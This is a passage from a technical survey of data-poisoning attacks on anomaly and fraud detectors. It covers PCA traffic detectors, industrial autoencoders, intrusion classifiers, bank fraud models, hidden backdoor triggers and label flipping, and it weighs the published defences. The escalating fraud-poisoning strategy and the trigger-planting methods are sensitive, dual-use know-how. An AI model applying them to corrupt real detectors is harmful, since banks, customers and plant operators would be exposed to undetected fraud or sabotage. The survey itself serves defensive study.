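Poisoning can also change how much variation a detector tolerates. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, by Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), studied this using data from Abilene, an American research network with 12 main nodes. The detector used the traffic volumes on the network's links to spot denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic.

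Every five minutes the network produces a list of 54 numbers, one for the traffic on each link. Data travelling between two nodes can cross several links, so the numbers tend to rise and fall together. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions in which such lists vary most. The detector treats the first four directions as normal variation. It subtracts each link's average from a new list, then splits the result, $y$, into the part $Py$ that those directions can reproduce and a residual, $y - Py$. It raises an alert when the residual is large.

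PCA picks directions by their variance, so an attacker can change which ones it picks by adding variance. For example, a detector might keep a single direction for a network with two links, whose traffic is independent and has a variance of 9 on the first link and 1 on the second. PCA picks the first link, so a flood of 10 units on the second leaves a residual of 10. If the attacker sends erratic extra traffic with a variance of 12 over the second link, that link's total variance rises to 13. PCA then picks the second link instead, and the same flood leaves no residual.

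In the Abilene experiments, the attacker controlled one node and added meaningless traffic, or chaff, along the route of a flood planned for the following week. Rubinstein and colleagues compared adding a fixed amount of chaff at random moments with adding more when the node was already busier than usual. The second method worked better because it used information about the real traffic.

On clean data, the detector missed 4% of the attacks. That rate doubled when chaff increased traffic on the affected links by an average of 4%, and it reached 24% when the increase was 10%.

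The boiling-frog attack spreads the poison over several retrainings, in steps small enough that the detector, after each retraining, classifies the next step as normal. In this version, the attacker raised traffic by only 5% a week for three weeks, after which a flood had a 50% chance of passing undetected. If the increases compound, the links end up carrying about 16% more traffic, which an operator might well mistake for ordinary growth.

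Keeping more than four directions did not protect the detector. The same group later developed a defence called ANTIDOTE, published in 2009, which measures variation with the median absolute deviation instead of the variance. The median absolute deviation is the median distance of the readings from their median.

The readings 97, 98, 99, 100, 101, 102 and 103 have a standard deviation of 2 and a median absolute deviation of 2. If chaff changes the last reading to 150, the standard deviation rises to about 18, but the median absolute deviation stays at 2. ANTIDOTE, a robust version of PCA, uses the directions in which the data has the largest median absolute deviation, and it also bases its alert threshold on medians. In its developers' tests, poisoning that badly distorted ordinary PCA had little effect on ANTIDOTE.

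The protection depends on most of the readings being clean, because an attacker who could alter more than half of them could also move the medians. The centroid model has a similar limit, where the attacker's share of the data determines how far the detector can move.

### Neural detectors in industrial plants

In the CUSUM alarm described earlier, a model of the plant predicts each sensor reading. Newer detectors often use a neural network called an autoencoder, which compresses readings into a short code and reconstructs them from it. The operator trains it on readings from normal operation, so it reconstructs normal readings well. The detector raises an alert when the difference between a reading and its reconstruction exceeds a threshold.

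Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, found that such detectors are hard to poison gradually. They used recordings, including some of real sensor attacks, from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. In their scenario, the attacker has taken over a sensor and knows everything about the detector. The operator regularly retrains the detector on recent readings that raised no alert, so the poison must stay below the threshold. The poisoned detector must also not start raising false alarms on clean data.

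The experiments tested two methods of computing the poison. The simpler one moves the false signal from a starting signal towards the planned attack in the largest steps that raise no alert. The other works backwards through the network's training to estimate which change in the poison would best hide the attack.

Neither method could hide any of the ten recorded attacks at full size. After Kravchik and Shabtai scaled the attacks down, the methods worked for four. One of the four was really a case of evasion, because the reduced attack was already below the threshold and needed no poison. Lowering the threshold stopped that attack, and adding two related sensors to the detector stopped the other three. Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that detectors based on a plant's physics are more robust than, for example, image classifiers. When the water level, the inflow and the state of a pump constrain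 one another, it is hard to teach the network a false level without disrupting its reconstruction of the other values.

A year later, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) reported nearly the opposite in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, using the same plant, type of detector and two methods. The simpler method hid all seven attacks they tried when the network looked at two time steps at once, and six of the seven when it looked at longer sequences of 10 to 30 steps.

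The later paper does not explain the reversal. Two of the attacks appear in both papers with the same four signals, so the extra sensors can't be the reason. Those two attacks failed in 2020 even at reduced size, but succeeded in 2021 after one or two poisoned sequences.

The most likely explanation is how the researchers constructed the attacks. In 2020 they used the recordings unmodified, and most of the false readings were far outside anything in the training data. In one attack, the level sensor read 1.8 on a scale where the highest normal value was 1.0. In another, a flow sensor was more than 20 times beyond the normal range. The recordings also contained only the false values, so nobody knew what the sensor would have read without the attack. The poisoning methods had to start from a weakened copy of the attack.

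In 2021 the team instead altered data from normal operation in the same way the original attacks had. They now had the true readings, so the poisoned data could start from those readings and drift away. They also dropped the attacks on flow and pressure sensors, including the most extreme ones.

The earlier experiments also retrained differently, adding the poison to the existing training set. The later ones continued training the current model on the new poison and only the latest part of the old data, which resembles the centroid detector's fixed window. This difference probably matters less, because both papers also tried another way of mixing old and new data and reached the same overall conclusions.

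So the two results are compatible. The first shows that an attacker can't easily get a wildly abnormal reading accepted. The second shows that someone who knows the detector and the true signal can carry out moderate attacks on a single sensor. The second case is closer to how a careful attacker would behave.

The network's design also limits which readings poisoning can hide. In the later experiments, normal readings ran from −0.5 to 0.5, and the network's last layer could not output a value above 1. The detector raises an alert when a reading differs from the output by more than 0.2, so any reading above 1.2 triggers one regardless of the training data.

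### Making the neural detectors harder to poison

Lowering the threshold helped most clearly in the 2021 experiments. Three of the seven attacks were so easy to hide at a threshold of 0.2, or already so close to it, that the researchers tested them at 0.1, where many attempts failed. They could lower the threshold to 0.05 on the plant's data without any false alarms. A loose threshold gives the attacker room for larger steps, just as a large radius does in the centroid model.

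The attacker generally had to use more poison when the network processed longer sequences. The longer sequences only slightly lowered the detector's F1 score (which combines recall with the accuracy of its alerts), from 0.846 for single steps to 0.824 for sequences of 40 steps.

Kravchik and colleagues also ran two detectors side by side on artificial signals, one with short sequences and one with long ones, and an alert from either counted as a detection. To hide one of the larger attacks, the attacker needed 8 poisoned sequences against the first detector alone, 5 against the second alone, and 62 against both together. The attacker still succeeded, but an operator is more likely to notice a campaign that long, and normal changes in the plant may undo it.

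All of these attackers knew the detector completely. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022), an extended version of the work, tested attackers who knew less, again on artificial signals. In 32 cases, the poison worked against a detector trained with the method the attacker had assumed. It still worked in 13 of those cases when the operator used a second training method, and in 9 with a third. When the operator used a different type of network, the poison failed in all 70 tests. It reduced that network's reconstruction error by a comparable amount, but not enough to prevent an alert.

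The same paper also used a simulated chemical plant, which, unlike recordings, reacts to its sensor readings. This made the attacker's work harder even without a detector. The plant's controllers compensated for small and medium falsifications, while large ones triggered an immediate safety shutdown. It took an extensive search to find four false signals that would shut the plant down stealthily, after the tampering had ended.

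It is uncertain how far these results apply to the much larger models in use today. Kravchik and Shabtai suggested in 2020 that their networks resisted poisoning partly because they were small, with too few parameters to learn the false signal without getting worse at reconstructing normal ones. If that is right, a larger network could be easier to poison, because it could learn the false signal and still reconstruct normal ones well. But operators usually train larger networks on more data, and in the 2020 experiments the amount of poison needed grew with the size of the training set.

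### Fifteen rounds against intrusion detectors

Supervised classifiers can drift in a similar way. *BEBP* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2018) studies classifiers that sort network connections into normal and abnormal. The attacker can't change labels and doesn't know the type of classifier, but knows the training data and can see how the classifier labels new points. In each round, the attacker adds points that lie close to the abnormal ones but that the current classifier still labels normal. The operator retrains on them as normal examples, which moves the boundary further into the abnormal region. The paper calls this version of the boiling-frog idea chronic poisoning.

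The researchers ran 15 rounds against six kinds of classifier on three public network datasets. The table gives the accuracy of one classifier, logistic regression, on data from the same source as the training set.

| Data | Before poisoning | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDDCUP99 | 97.9% | 93.1% | 87.5% | 81.2% |
| NSL-KDD | 85.4% | 88.2% | 80.5% | 73.2% |
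| Kyoto 2006+ | 98.3% | 93.4% | 81.0% | 54.2% |

Other classifiers did worse. Naive Bayes, a simple method that treats the features as independent, fell from 92.6% to 36.8% on the KDDCUP99 data.

However, the amount of poison was large. Li and colleagues let the attacker add up to 7% of the size of the training set in each round, and the additions stayed in. At the full allowance, poison makes up more than a quarter of the training data after five rounds and more than half after fifteen. Few outsiders could supply that much of a large company's traffic. The drop over the first five rounds is probably a better guide to a realistic attack, though even that assumes a powerful attacker.

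During the first five rounds, the classifier's accuracy rose in the NSL-KDD row but fell from 77.3% to 70.5% on a separate official test set. An operator who tested only on data from the usual source would have concluded that retraining was improving the detector.

The share of malicious events in the data also affects how visible the damage is in the detector's accuracy. About 71% of the connections in the KDDCUP99 evaluation data were attacks, so missed attacks lowered accuracy quickly. A classifier that called every connection normal would have been 29% accurate. At the example bank, where one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a detector that called every payment legitimate would be 99.9% accurate.

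## Poisoning a bank's fraud model with accepted transactions

Frauds that a bank's model misses usually enter its next training set as legitimate payments. In *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023), Paladini, Monti and colleagues simulated an attacker who exploits this. To their knowledge, it was the first study of poisoning in fraud detection.

### From an accepted fraud to a larger one

The simulated attacker has already taken over some customers' online banking, for example with malware, and can watch their accounts and make transfers in their names. The attacker also has a stand-in for the bank's fraud model, trained on other banking data, and uses it to test each fraudulent transfer before making it. If the stand-in flags the transfer, the attacker tries a smaller amount, and gives up when the amount is no longer worth stealing.

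The bank's model scores each transfer the attacker sends. If the model raises an alert, the bank freezes the account and the attacker can no longer steal from that victim. Otherwise the transfer goes through, and the bank stores it as legitimate. At the next retraining, the model learns from it as an example of honest behaviour. The attacker then tries larger transfers from the same accounts.

The attacker doesn't control any labels. The default label turns a successful evasion into poison. (Attackers who can also bend labels, for example with false disputes, have a further route.)

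An accepted fraud may also help the attacker before any retraining, by changing the customer's profile. The models assess a transfer partly by the customer's recent history, such as the total sent in the past 30 days. The bank calculates these figures from transfers it has recorded as legitimate, including accepted frauds. Suppose a customer made ten transfers last month, averaging €200. A transfer of €800 would be €600 above the average. If the bank first accepts a fraud of €750, the average rises to €250, and the €800 transfer is only €550 above it.

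### The simulation

The data came from an Italian bank. The bank's models used about 476,000 transfers from October 2014 to February 2015, and the attacker's stand-in model used about 588,000 from 2012 and 2013. The records contained few known frauds, so the researchers added synthetic ones until fraud made up roughly 1% of each dataset. The newer dataset had about 600 real frauds and about 4,200 synthetic ones, while the older one had only synthetic frauds.

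Paladini and colleagues attacked six types of model:

- logistic regression
- a support vector machine, which here separates fraud from honest transfers with a flat boundary
- a small neural network
- a random forest
- XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees one after another
- an "active learning" system that combines the random forest with an autoencoder

They also varied how much the attacker knew. An attacker with no knowledge of the model has only some of the victims' past transfers. One with partial knowledge also knows which features the model uses and how often the bank retrains it. One with full knowledge uses an exact copy of the bank's model as the stand-in.

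In each simulation the attacker targeted thirty randomly chosen customers for two months, using a greedy, medium or conservative strategy. The greedy strategy raised the amounts fastest. The published figures are averages of three runs.

The researchers had tuned the models to flag transactions readily. On test data without the attack, the models caught 90–94% of the frauds, but 79–88% of their alerts were false. That is roughly 120 to 260 false alarms a day, more than the 100 cards a day that investigators could check in the experiments of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues. The Milan team argues that models tuned this way are the hardest to attack.

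### What the attacker stole

With no knowledge or partial knowledge, the attacker stole between €41,995 and €388,342, depending on the model and strategy. The models detected the attack on 53–91% of the victims. With full knowledge, the attacker stole between €213,026 and €1,029,231 and was never detected, because this attacker sends only transfers that an exact copy of the model has already accepted.

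The table shows results averaged over the three strategies, with the bank retraining its model every two weeks. The false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate transfers in the test data that raised an alert.

| Model | False-alarm rate | Stolen, no knowledge | Stolen, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 4.4% | €291,000 | €920,000 |
| Neural network | 4.6% | €267,000 | €502,000 |
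| Logistic regression | 4.9% | €256,000 | €673,000 |
| XGBoost | 5.0% | €187,000 | €424,000 |
| Random forest | 7.3% | €55,000 | €294,000 |
| Active learning | 9.4% | €53,000 | €274,000 |

Paladini and colleagues suggest that the "shallower" models (the first three in the table) let the attacker steal more. But the false-alarm rates may explain much of the difference. In the no-knowledge column, models with higher false-alarm rates have lower losses, without exception. A model that stops 9% of honest transfers will probably also stop more of the disguised frauds. Six models are too few to settle this, and a fair comparison would first set them all to the same false-alarm rate.

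Knowing the model's features and retraining schedule gave the attacker no consistent advantage over knowing nothing. With this partial knowledge, the attacker stole more under every strategy only against the random forest. Keeping those two details secret may therefore protect a bank less than expected. A leak of the complete model would be much worse. Against the random forest, the attacker with full knowledge stole about five to six times as much as the one with none.

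### How much was poisoning?

Each fraud had to evade the model to succeed. The attacker may also have stolen more because the model had learned from earlier frauds, but Paladini and colleagues' results can't separate this poisoning effect from evasion. To measure it directly, they would have had to repeat the attack against a model that never retrained, or one that retrained without the attacker's transfers.

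When the attacker had limited knowledge, the amount stolen rose by an average of 21–128% a week. Poisoning may explain some of this growth, but the attacker also tried to steal more after each success. The thefts could therefore have grown even if the model had not changed, as long as its blind spots were large enough.

The set of victims also changed during the attack. In 34 of the 36 combinations of model, strategy and limited knowledge, the median detected fraud came less than 14 days after the attack began, so many detections probably came before the first fortnightly retraining had any effect. After that, the attacker was left with the accounts where the model had already missed fraud, and an unchanged model might well have kept missing it.

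If retraining on accepted frauds was the main cause of the losses, its frequency should matter. Paladini and colleagues found no substantial difference between weekly and fortnightly retraining in most cases. The one clear exception was an attacker with full knowledge facing the neural network, who stole €729,000–914,000 under weekly retraining and €461,000–555,000 under fortnightly retraining. This is probably the paper's best hint of a poisoning effect, but the attacker works in rounds that follow the retraining schedule, so weekly retraining also seems to allow more rounds of increases.

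The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. In a later test of another defence, the random forest's losses rose by 46% against an attacker with no knowledge and fell by 32% against one with partial knowledge. The researchers attribute such swings to chance in which customers the attacker drew.

The amount of poison was also small. The published rates imply about 55 to 114 accepted frauds when the attacker had limited knowledge, and about 100 to 200 with full knowledge, among some 476,000 transfers. So few events would have a negligible effect on the centroid detector described earlier, because of the bound on a minority attacker. That bound doesn't apply to these classifiers, but it would probably still take more poison than this to greatly change the model's overall behaviour.

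A later, larger fraud could get through for any of three reasons. The model may have had a blind spot all along, the earlier frauds may have changed the customer's profile, or retraining may have changed the model. Researchers could separate these explanations by attacking three copies of the bank's system. The first would use the accepted frauds in both its training data and its customer profiles, the second only in its profiles, and the third in neither. The difference in losses between the first two would measure the effect of poisoning. Until someone reports such a comparison, evasion alone could plausibly account for most of the losses.

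### Victims who never complain

In the simulation, the attacker can keep stealing from a victim until the model flags a fraud. The simulation leaves out customer complaints, even though the thefts continue for up to two months. In the €388,342 case, victims lost about €13,000 each on average.

*Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Ventura's master's thesis from the same university, reports even larger losses. Ventura attacked eight models and let the attacker manipulate more features of each transfer. With full knowledge and a conservative strategy, this attacker stole between about €975,000 and more than €2,500,000 from 15 victims through transfers within Italy. The upper figure is over €166,000 per victim, a loss that few customers would fail to notice for eight weeks. Transfers abroad, which look more suspicious, brought in only about €70,000–175,000. The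 data seem to come from the same bank, so the thesis doesn't independently confirm the first results.

At a real bank, a customer's complaint can stop the theft and correct the label, so that the model learns to catch similar frauds. How much this helps depends on how quickly customers notice the theft. In the card data cited earlier, the bank blocked most of the known compromised cards within ten days.

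Such a delay would matter a great deal in this attack, because most of the money leaves late. In the €388,342 case, thefts grew by an average of 82% a week. If that growth had been steady, the first two weeks would account for this share of the eight-week total:

$$\frac{1 + 1.82}{1 + 1.82 + 1.82^2 + \cdots + 1.82^7} \approx 2\%.$$

Customers who complained within two weeks could therefore have prevented nearly all the loss. The simulation is more realistic for accounts whose owners rarely check them, or for businesses that make so many transfers that a few extra are hard to notice.

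### Training on imitation frauds

Paladini and colleagues also tested a defence in which the bank creates its own examples of disguised fraud. The bank takes real transfers at random and keeps the amount and time, which a careful thief would imitate, but changes details that are harder to imitate, such as the receiving account and internet connection. In the paper's example, a €3,100 transfer to an Italian account becomes a €3,100 transfer to a Spanish account through a different internet provider.

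The bank then scores these imitations with a preliminary version of the model. It takes the ones the model classifies as legitimate, labels them as fraud, and puts them in the training set in place of the original transfers before training the final model. The labels are correct because the bank made the imitations itself, so it doesn't have to wait for complaints.

The table shows the average change in the amount stolen, again with fortnightly retraining.

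| Model | No knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | −91% | −73% |
| Neural network | −57% | −35% |
| Logistic regression | −75% | −56% |
| XGBoost | −99% | −76% |
| Random forest | −93% | −70% |
| Active learning | −6% | −24% |

XGBoost had no losses against an attacker with partial knowledge. The defence also reduced losses against an attacker with full knowledge, including knowledge of the defence.

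The active learning system benefited least from the defence, and sometimes did worse with it. Against a conservative attacker with no knowledge, its losses rose by 32%, from €46,622 to €61,491. Under weekly retraining, some of its losses rose by up to 39%. These increases may be due to chance, since the choice of victims alone seems to cause swings of that size, but the bank could hardly count on the defence to help this model much.

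However, false alarms rose by 13–83%, depending on the model. At the example bank, which has 9,200 false alarms a month, that would be about 1,200 to 7,600 more. A bank could also flag more transactions just by lowering the alert threshold. Paladini and colleagues didn't test whether this would have reduced losses as much for the same number of false alarms, so it is hard to know how much of the benefit came from the imitations.

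They did test two other defences. One, proposed by Paudice and colleagues, removed unusual examples from the training data. It brought no consistent benefit because the attacker's transfers resemble the customers' own. The other, a standard form of adversarial training for image classifiers, added small calculated changes to the training examples. They tried it only on the neural network, where it didn't consistently help.

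The imitation frauds mainly helped the models catch an attacker's first attempts. Once one fraud got through, later and larger ones often did too. Paladini and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had been poisoned by then. The selection effect described above could also explain it, since the defence leaves the attacker with only the accounts where the model is weakest. In one case the defence cut the support vector machine's losses by 68%, yet the weekly growth in thefts tripled. That growth rate is not very informative, because by the end the model had protected all but one or two of the thirty victims.

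The defence assumes that the bank starts with clean training data and knows what kind of attack to expect. The first assumption may be hard to meet, because a bank that has used default labels for years would have to check its old data before relying on it.

### Can fraudsters send enough transactions?

Lunghi and colleagues doubt that fraudsters can add enough transactions to poison a production model. They published their paper two months before the Milan study and were not responding to it. The paper contains no experiment on poisoning.

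The attack may be harder to carry out on a larger set of payments. In the Milan simulations where the attacker had limited knowledge, accepted frauds made up at most 0.024% of the transfers. To reach the same share of the 75 million card payments studied by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, fraudsters would need about 18,000 accepted frauds. Stolen cards cost money, and banks' automatic checks limit how often a fraudster can use each one.

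Real fraudsters also get less reliable feedback than the simulated attacker. As Lunghi and colleagues point out, a bank may approve a payment and still block the card later, when an investigator reviews the payment. A fraudster therefore can't be sure that an approved payment fooled the system. Fraudsters also can't see some of the features the model uses, such as the recent number of frauds at a particular shop's payment terminal.

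But Lunghi and colleagues qualify their own argument later in the paper. Retraining can give recent data a disproportionate influence, so a fraudster may need fewer transactions than the total volume suggests. How much this helps depends on how quickly the model discounts old data. The Milan models gave a transfer that was $t$ hours old the weight

$$w = e^{-t/k},$$

with $k = 4{,}380$ hours, or about half a year. The newer dataset covers only four months, so even its oldest transfers counted about half as much as the newest, and the attacker gained little from the weighting. A model trained on the latest week alone would be much easier to influence.

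The attacker in the Milan study also needed only thirty accounts to steal large sums, without changing how the model treats everyone. Affecting a few customers, or a small product with its own model, might take far fewer transactions than changing the model's behavior across the whole bank. This narrower poisoning seems feasible, though these experiments don't demonstrate it. Most fraudsters probably couldn't poison a large bank's main model through accepted payments alone.

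Lunghi and colleagues warn that overestimating the threat is also harmful. A bank that defends against a rare attack may face more false alarms every day, or miss ordinary frauds because its model is less accurate. The increase in false alarms under the Milan defence shows that this harm can be substantial.

### Attacks with more access to the training data

Some studies assume the attacker has much more control over the data. *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (Ermilova, Kovtun and colleagues, 2024) studies hidden triggers, or backdoors. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a particular pattern, and then gives the answer the attacker wants.

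Their models read a customer's purchases as a sequence of codes for types of merchant. The researchers added one or two rare codes to the end of 10% of the training sequences and reversed the labels of those sequences. Adding the same codes to a new sequence was then supposed to reverse the trained model's answer. One to three codes were enough in most cases, but the attack failed on some combinations of model and dataset.

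The models predicted whether a customer would leave the bank, which of two age groups the customer belonged to, or whether the customer was married. None of these tasks was fraud detection. Even without poison, the models were only 55–64% accurate, where guessing would give about 50%. It may be easier to hide a trigger in a model that has learned so little.

The trigger often had little effect on accuracy for ordinary customers, so a routine accuracy check could miss the poisoning. Comparing individual predictions revealed more. In one test, a poisoned model and a clean one made the same prediction for only 62% of ordinary customers when predicting who would leave, and for 87% when predicting marital status. A bank could compare its old and new models this way after each retraining. But two clean versions of such weak models might also disagree often, so the bank would first need to know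 how much disagreement is normal.

Ermilova and colleagues also tested better-hidden versions in which the attacker alters the model itself, which would require an insider or a compromised supplier. Even the basic version requires poisoning 10% of the training data. That is over 200 times the largest share in the Milan simulations, so outsiders are unlikely to supply nearly that much. A fraudster could get frauds labeled "legitimate" by default, but only those that the current model already accepts.

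In a more recent experiment on insurance fraud, reported in *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025), poisoning reduced a model's recall from 88% to 47%. This appears to be the experiment that the survey *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026) describes as random label flipping, in which the attacker directly reverses labels in the training data. That makes it a poor test of the Milan attack, in which the attacker can't change any label. The damage would also have been hard to overlook, because the model's overall accuracy fell from 97.2% to 74.5%.

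## What wrong labels do to a classifier and to its reported performance

The flipped labels in the insurance experiment lowered accuracy so much that an operator would almost certainly have noticed. But wrong labels can also stop a detector from flagging one kind of fraud while its reported performance stays the same or improves. The outcome depends mostly on which cases are mislabeled and whether the test labels contain the same errors.

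### The fraud rate a classifier learns

Consider a group of payments that look alike to a classifier, such as late-night first purchases at one type of shop. Call the group a region, and let $p$ be the true share of fraud in it. Suppose the bank records a share $f$ of the region's frauds as legitimate and a share $g$ of its legitimate payments as fraud. Frauds with a fraud label then make up $(1-f)p$ of the region, and legitimate payments with a fraud label make up $g(1-p)$. A classifier with enough data and enough flexibility learns the sum:

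$$q = (1-f)\,p + g\,(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.30$, $f = 0.40$ and $g = 0$, the learned value is 0.18. A detector that raises alerts at 0.20 used to flag every payment in this region and now flags none. The classifier has fitted its data correctly, since 18% of the region's payments carry a fraud label.

When $g = 0$, alerts stop once $f$ exceeds $1 - t/p$, where $t$ is the alert threshold. At a threshold of 0.20, this means that more than 9% of the labels on fraud must be wrong in a region where $p = 0.22$, a third where $p = 0.30$, and 78% where $p = 0.90$. Wrong labels therefore help an adversary most when their frauds already score only slightly above the threshold.

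Labeling honest payments as fraud creates false alarms. In a region where 1% of payments are fraudulent, recording a fifth of the honest ones as fraud raises the fraud probability the classifier learns to about 0.21.

### Twelve wrong labels

Suppose the example bank, which has 1,000 frauds a month, gets 100 payments a month in the region with $p = 0.30$, 30 of them fraudulent. Twelve wrong labels on those 30 frauds are enough to stop the region's alerts. If the same twelve errors are spread at random among all 1,000 frauds, $f$ is 1.2% everywhere. The region's learned value then falls only to about 0.296, and alerts stop only in regions with a true fraud rate between 0.200 and about 0.202.

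Even a large error does limited harm to the ranking of payments if it is uniform and one-sided. With $g = 0$ and the same $f$ everywhere, each learned value is $(1-f)p$, so a region with more fraud still scores higher than one with less. What happens to the alerts depends on how the bank sets its threshold. If $f$ is 40% and the threshold stays at 0.20, alerts stop in every region where the true fraud rate is below a third. A bank that simply investigates the $k$ riskiest payments would pick the same ones as before. (The ranking also survives uniform errors in both directions, as long as $f + g < 1$. In practice it gets somewhat noisier, because the classifier has fewer correct examples.)

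The formula assumes a classifier flexible enough to treat one region differently from its neighbours. A simpler model has to compromise between them. Help Net Security's *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms* describes an experiment on a small artificial set of online orders. In it, 100 poisoned points cut the accuracy of a linear model from 91.5% to 56%, and that of a more flexible support vector machine from 95% to 81.5%. But the support vector machine learned exceptions more easily, and forcing errors on chosen orders took only 12 poisoned points, compared with 21 for the linear model.

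### Experiments with flipped labels

Early work on deliberate label flipping focused on support vector machines. In 2011 Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov proposed a support vector machine that tolerates wrong labels. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) says their method assumes that each label flips independently with the same probability. In 2012 Xiao and colleagues studied an attacker who chooses which labels to flip, a case that assumption excludes.

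Many experiments still flip labels at random. Bhargava and Stamp (2025) did so in *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, using ten kinds of model that sort malware into seven families. Their support vector machine's accuracy hardly changed until more than 60% of the labels were wrong, while their random forest's accuracy fell almost linearly from the start.

The 60% figure is much less reassuring for fraud detection. With seven families, a flipped label can be any of six wrong ones. If the flips are spread evenly among them, the correct label remains the most common until about 86% are wrong. Fraud detection has only two labels, so the wrong one becomes the most common once more than half are flipped.

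It is also unclear which models tolerate wrong labels best. On image data, *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) found random forests more stable than two linear models when 5–20% of the labels were wrong.

Scattered label errors often have little effect on a classifier's performance. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) flipped up to 13,395 suspect labels, with a training set of 100,000 apps. The largest change in the model's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, was from 0.794 to 0.789. For fraudulent bank-account applications, *GFLC* (2025) cites a 2024 study by e Silva and colleagues in which errors on the fraud labels alone barely affected performance. *GFLC* suggests that there were too few frauds, and so too few wrong labels,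 to matter. Random errors confined to one class would also leave any measure based on ranking mostly unchanged.

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) compares scattered and concentrated errors on the same network-intrusion data. It tests two models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, which read a table of labelled examples each time they make a prediction, so wrong labels take effect without retraining. Relabelling attacks as benign at a rate of 10% left both models more than 99% accurate on one of the two datasets. At 20%, TabPFN-2.5 was still 98.9% accurate, while TabICL fell to 88.2%, with large differences between runs.

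The formula suggests why the models tolerated so many errors. Attacks in these data are easy to tell from normal traffic, so $p$ is close to 1 in the regions they occupy. Even if 40% of the attacks were mislabeled, the learned value would be about 0.60, still above one half. For fraud in a region where $p = 0.30$, the value is below one half even when every label is correct.

Concentrated errors had a much larger effect. Nassiri and colleagues put an artificial marker on 10 of the 2,000 example rows and labelled them benign. TabPFN-2.5 then accepted 96% of attacks that carried the marker, and TabICL 99.7%. Accuracy on unmarked traffic stayed above 99.8% even with 40 times as many poisoned rows. This attack requires control of the features as well as the labels, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a wrong label.

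Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, report a similar contrast for eight malware detectors trained on the verdicts of antivirus products. They concentrated wrong labels around 60 target files, half of them malicious and half harmless. The detectors misclassified 92% of the targets on average, although the poison for each target made up only 0.06% of the training data. Their average F1 score on clean data fell by no more than 0.15 percentage points.

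### When the threshold moves too

Wrong labels can also mislead an operator who uses them to set the alert threshold. The table compares clean and contaminated training data in two studies, *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) and *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026). *Feature-Context Consistency* mixed fraud into training data that its detector assumed to be legitimate. Its recall figures are only for the type of fraud where recall fell most, in which fraudsters disguise their connections.

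| Data | Wrong labels | AUC | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware files | none | 0.992 | 94.7% | 3.2% |
| Malware files | 2.85% | 0.992 | 86.0% | 0.9% |
| XBlock accounts | none | 0.99 | 80.5% | 4.6% |
| XBlock accounts | 10% | 0.99 | 39.0% | 2.7% |
| Reddit accounts | none | 0.98 | 65.5% | 4.0% |
| Reddit accounts | 10% | 0.98 | 66.0% | 5.0% |

In the malware study, the share of malicious files the detector missed rose from 5.3% to 14.0%, while the AUC barely changed. The alert threshold had risen from 0.60 to 0.79. A high-scoring malicious file labelled benign looks like a false alarm, so an operator trying to limit false alarms will probably raise the threshold. *Feature-Context Consistency* also calibrated its threshold on contaminated data. AUC covers all thresholds, so it does not show a loss caused by choosing the wrong one. Since the malware detector still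 ranked files almost as well as before, a lower threshold could probably have recovered much of the lost recall.

Neither result is large enough to show how common this is. Dolejš and colleagues used a subset of 12,500 files and a single round of poisoning. Larger amounts of more heavily altered files did less damage, and recall stayed at 93% or above. On XBlock, contamination of 0.8% caused no loss. On the Reddit data, recall fell by 2 percentage points at the lowest contamination level but was above the clean figure at the two higher levels.

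The wrong labels seem to have caused the damage, because the same altered files did no harm when Dolejš and colleagues labelled them correctly. Kozák and Jureček (2025), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, also found that manipulated files with true labels had little effect. When such files made up 10% of the training data, the detection rate stayed between 60% and 64%, compared with 62% without them.

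### Learning from confirmed fraud and unlabelled cases

One response to default labels is positive-unlabelled learning, which treats cases with default labels as unlabelled and trains a model on them alongside confirmed frauds. *Tax Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Bourazas, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 550 firms in the Greek energy market that the tax authority had prioritised for inspection. Inspectors had confirmed violations at 37 of the firms. The others had either passed an inspection or not had one.

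The model assumes that a confirmed violation is real and that the records miss every true violation with the same probability, $\eta$. The recorded rate is then $(1-\eta)p$, which is the label-error formula with $f = \eta$ and $g = 0$. A case without a fraud label still has some probability of being fraudulent:

$$h = \frac{\eta p}{1 - (1-\eta)p}.$$

In the earlier region, with $p = 0.30$ and $\eta = 0.40$, this is about 15%. A model that assumes the default labels are correct would treat the same cases as certainly legitimate.

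The labels alone are not enough to find $\eta$. A recorded rate of 0.18 could mean that 18% of cases are fraudulent and the records miss none, or that 30% are fraudulent and the records miss 40% of those. Bourazas and colleagues assume that some firms are almost certain to be in violation. If the records confirm a violation at only 60% of such firms, the miss rate must be about 40%. They also start from the tax authority's view that inspections succeed more often than they fail.

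The test used simulated data with 400 firms and 45 frauds, 15 of which were unrecorded. In one version, the unrecorded frauds were chosen at random. In the other, the least suspicious frauds were the most likely to go unrecorded. The model could use each firm's figures and a network of connections between firms. An AUC of 0.5 would mean it ranked the unrecorded frauds no better than chance.

| Result | Random misses | Least suspicious missed first |
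|---|---|---|
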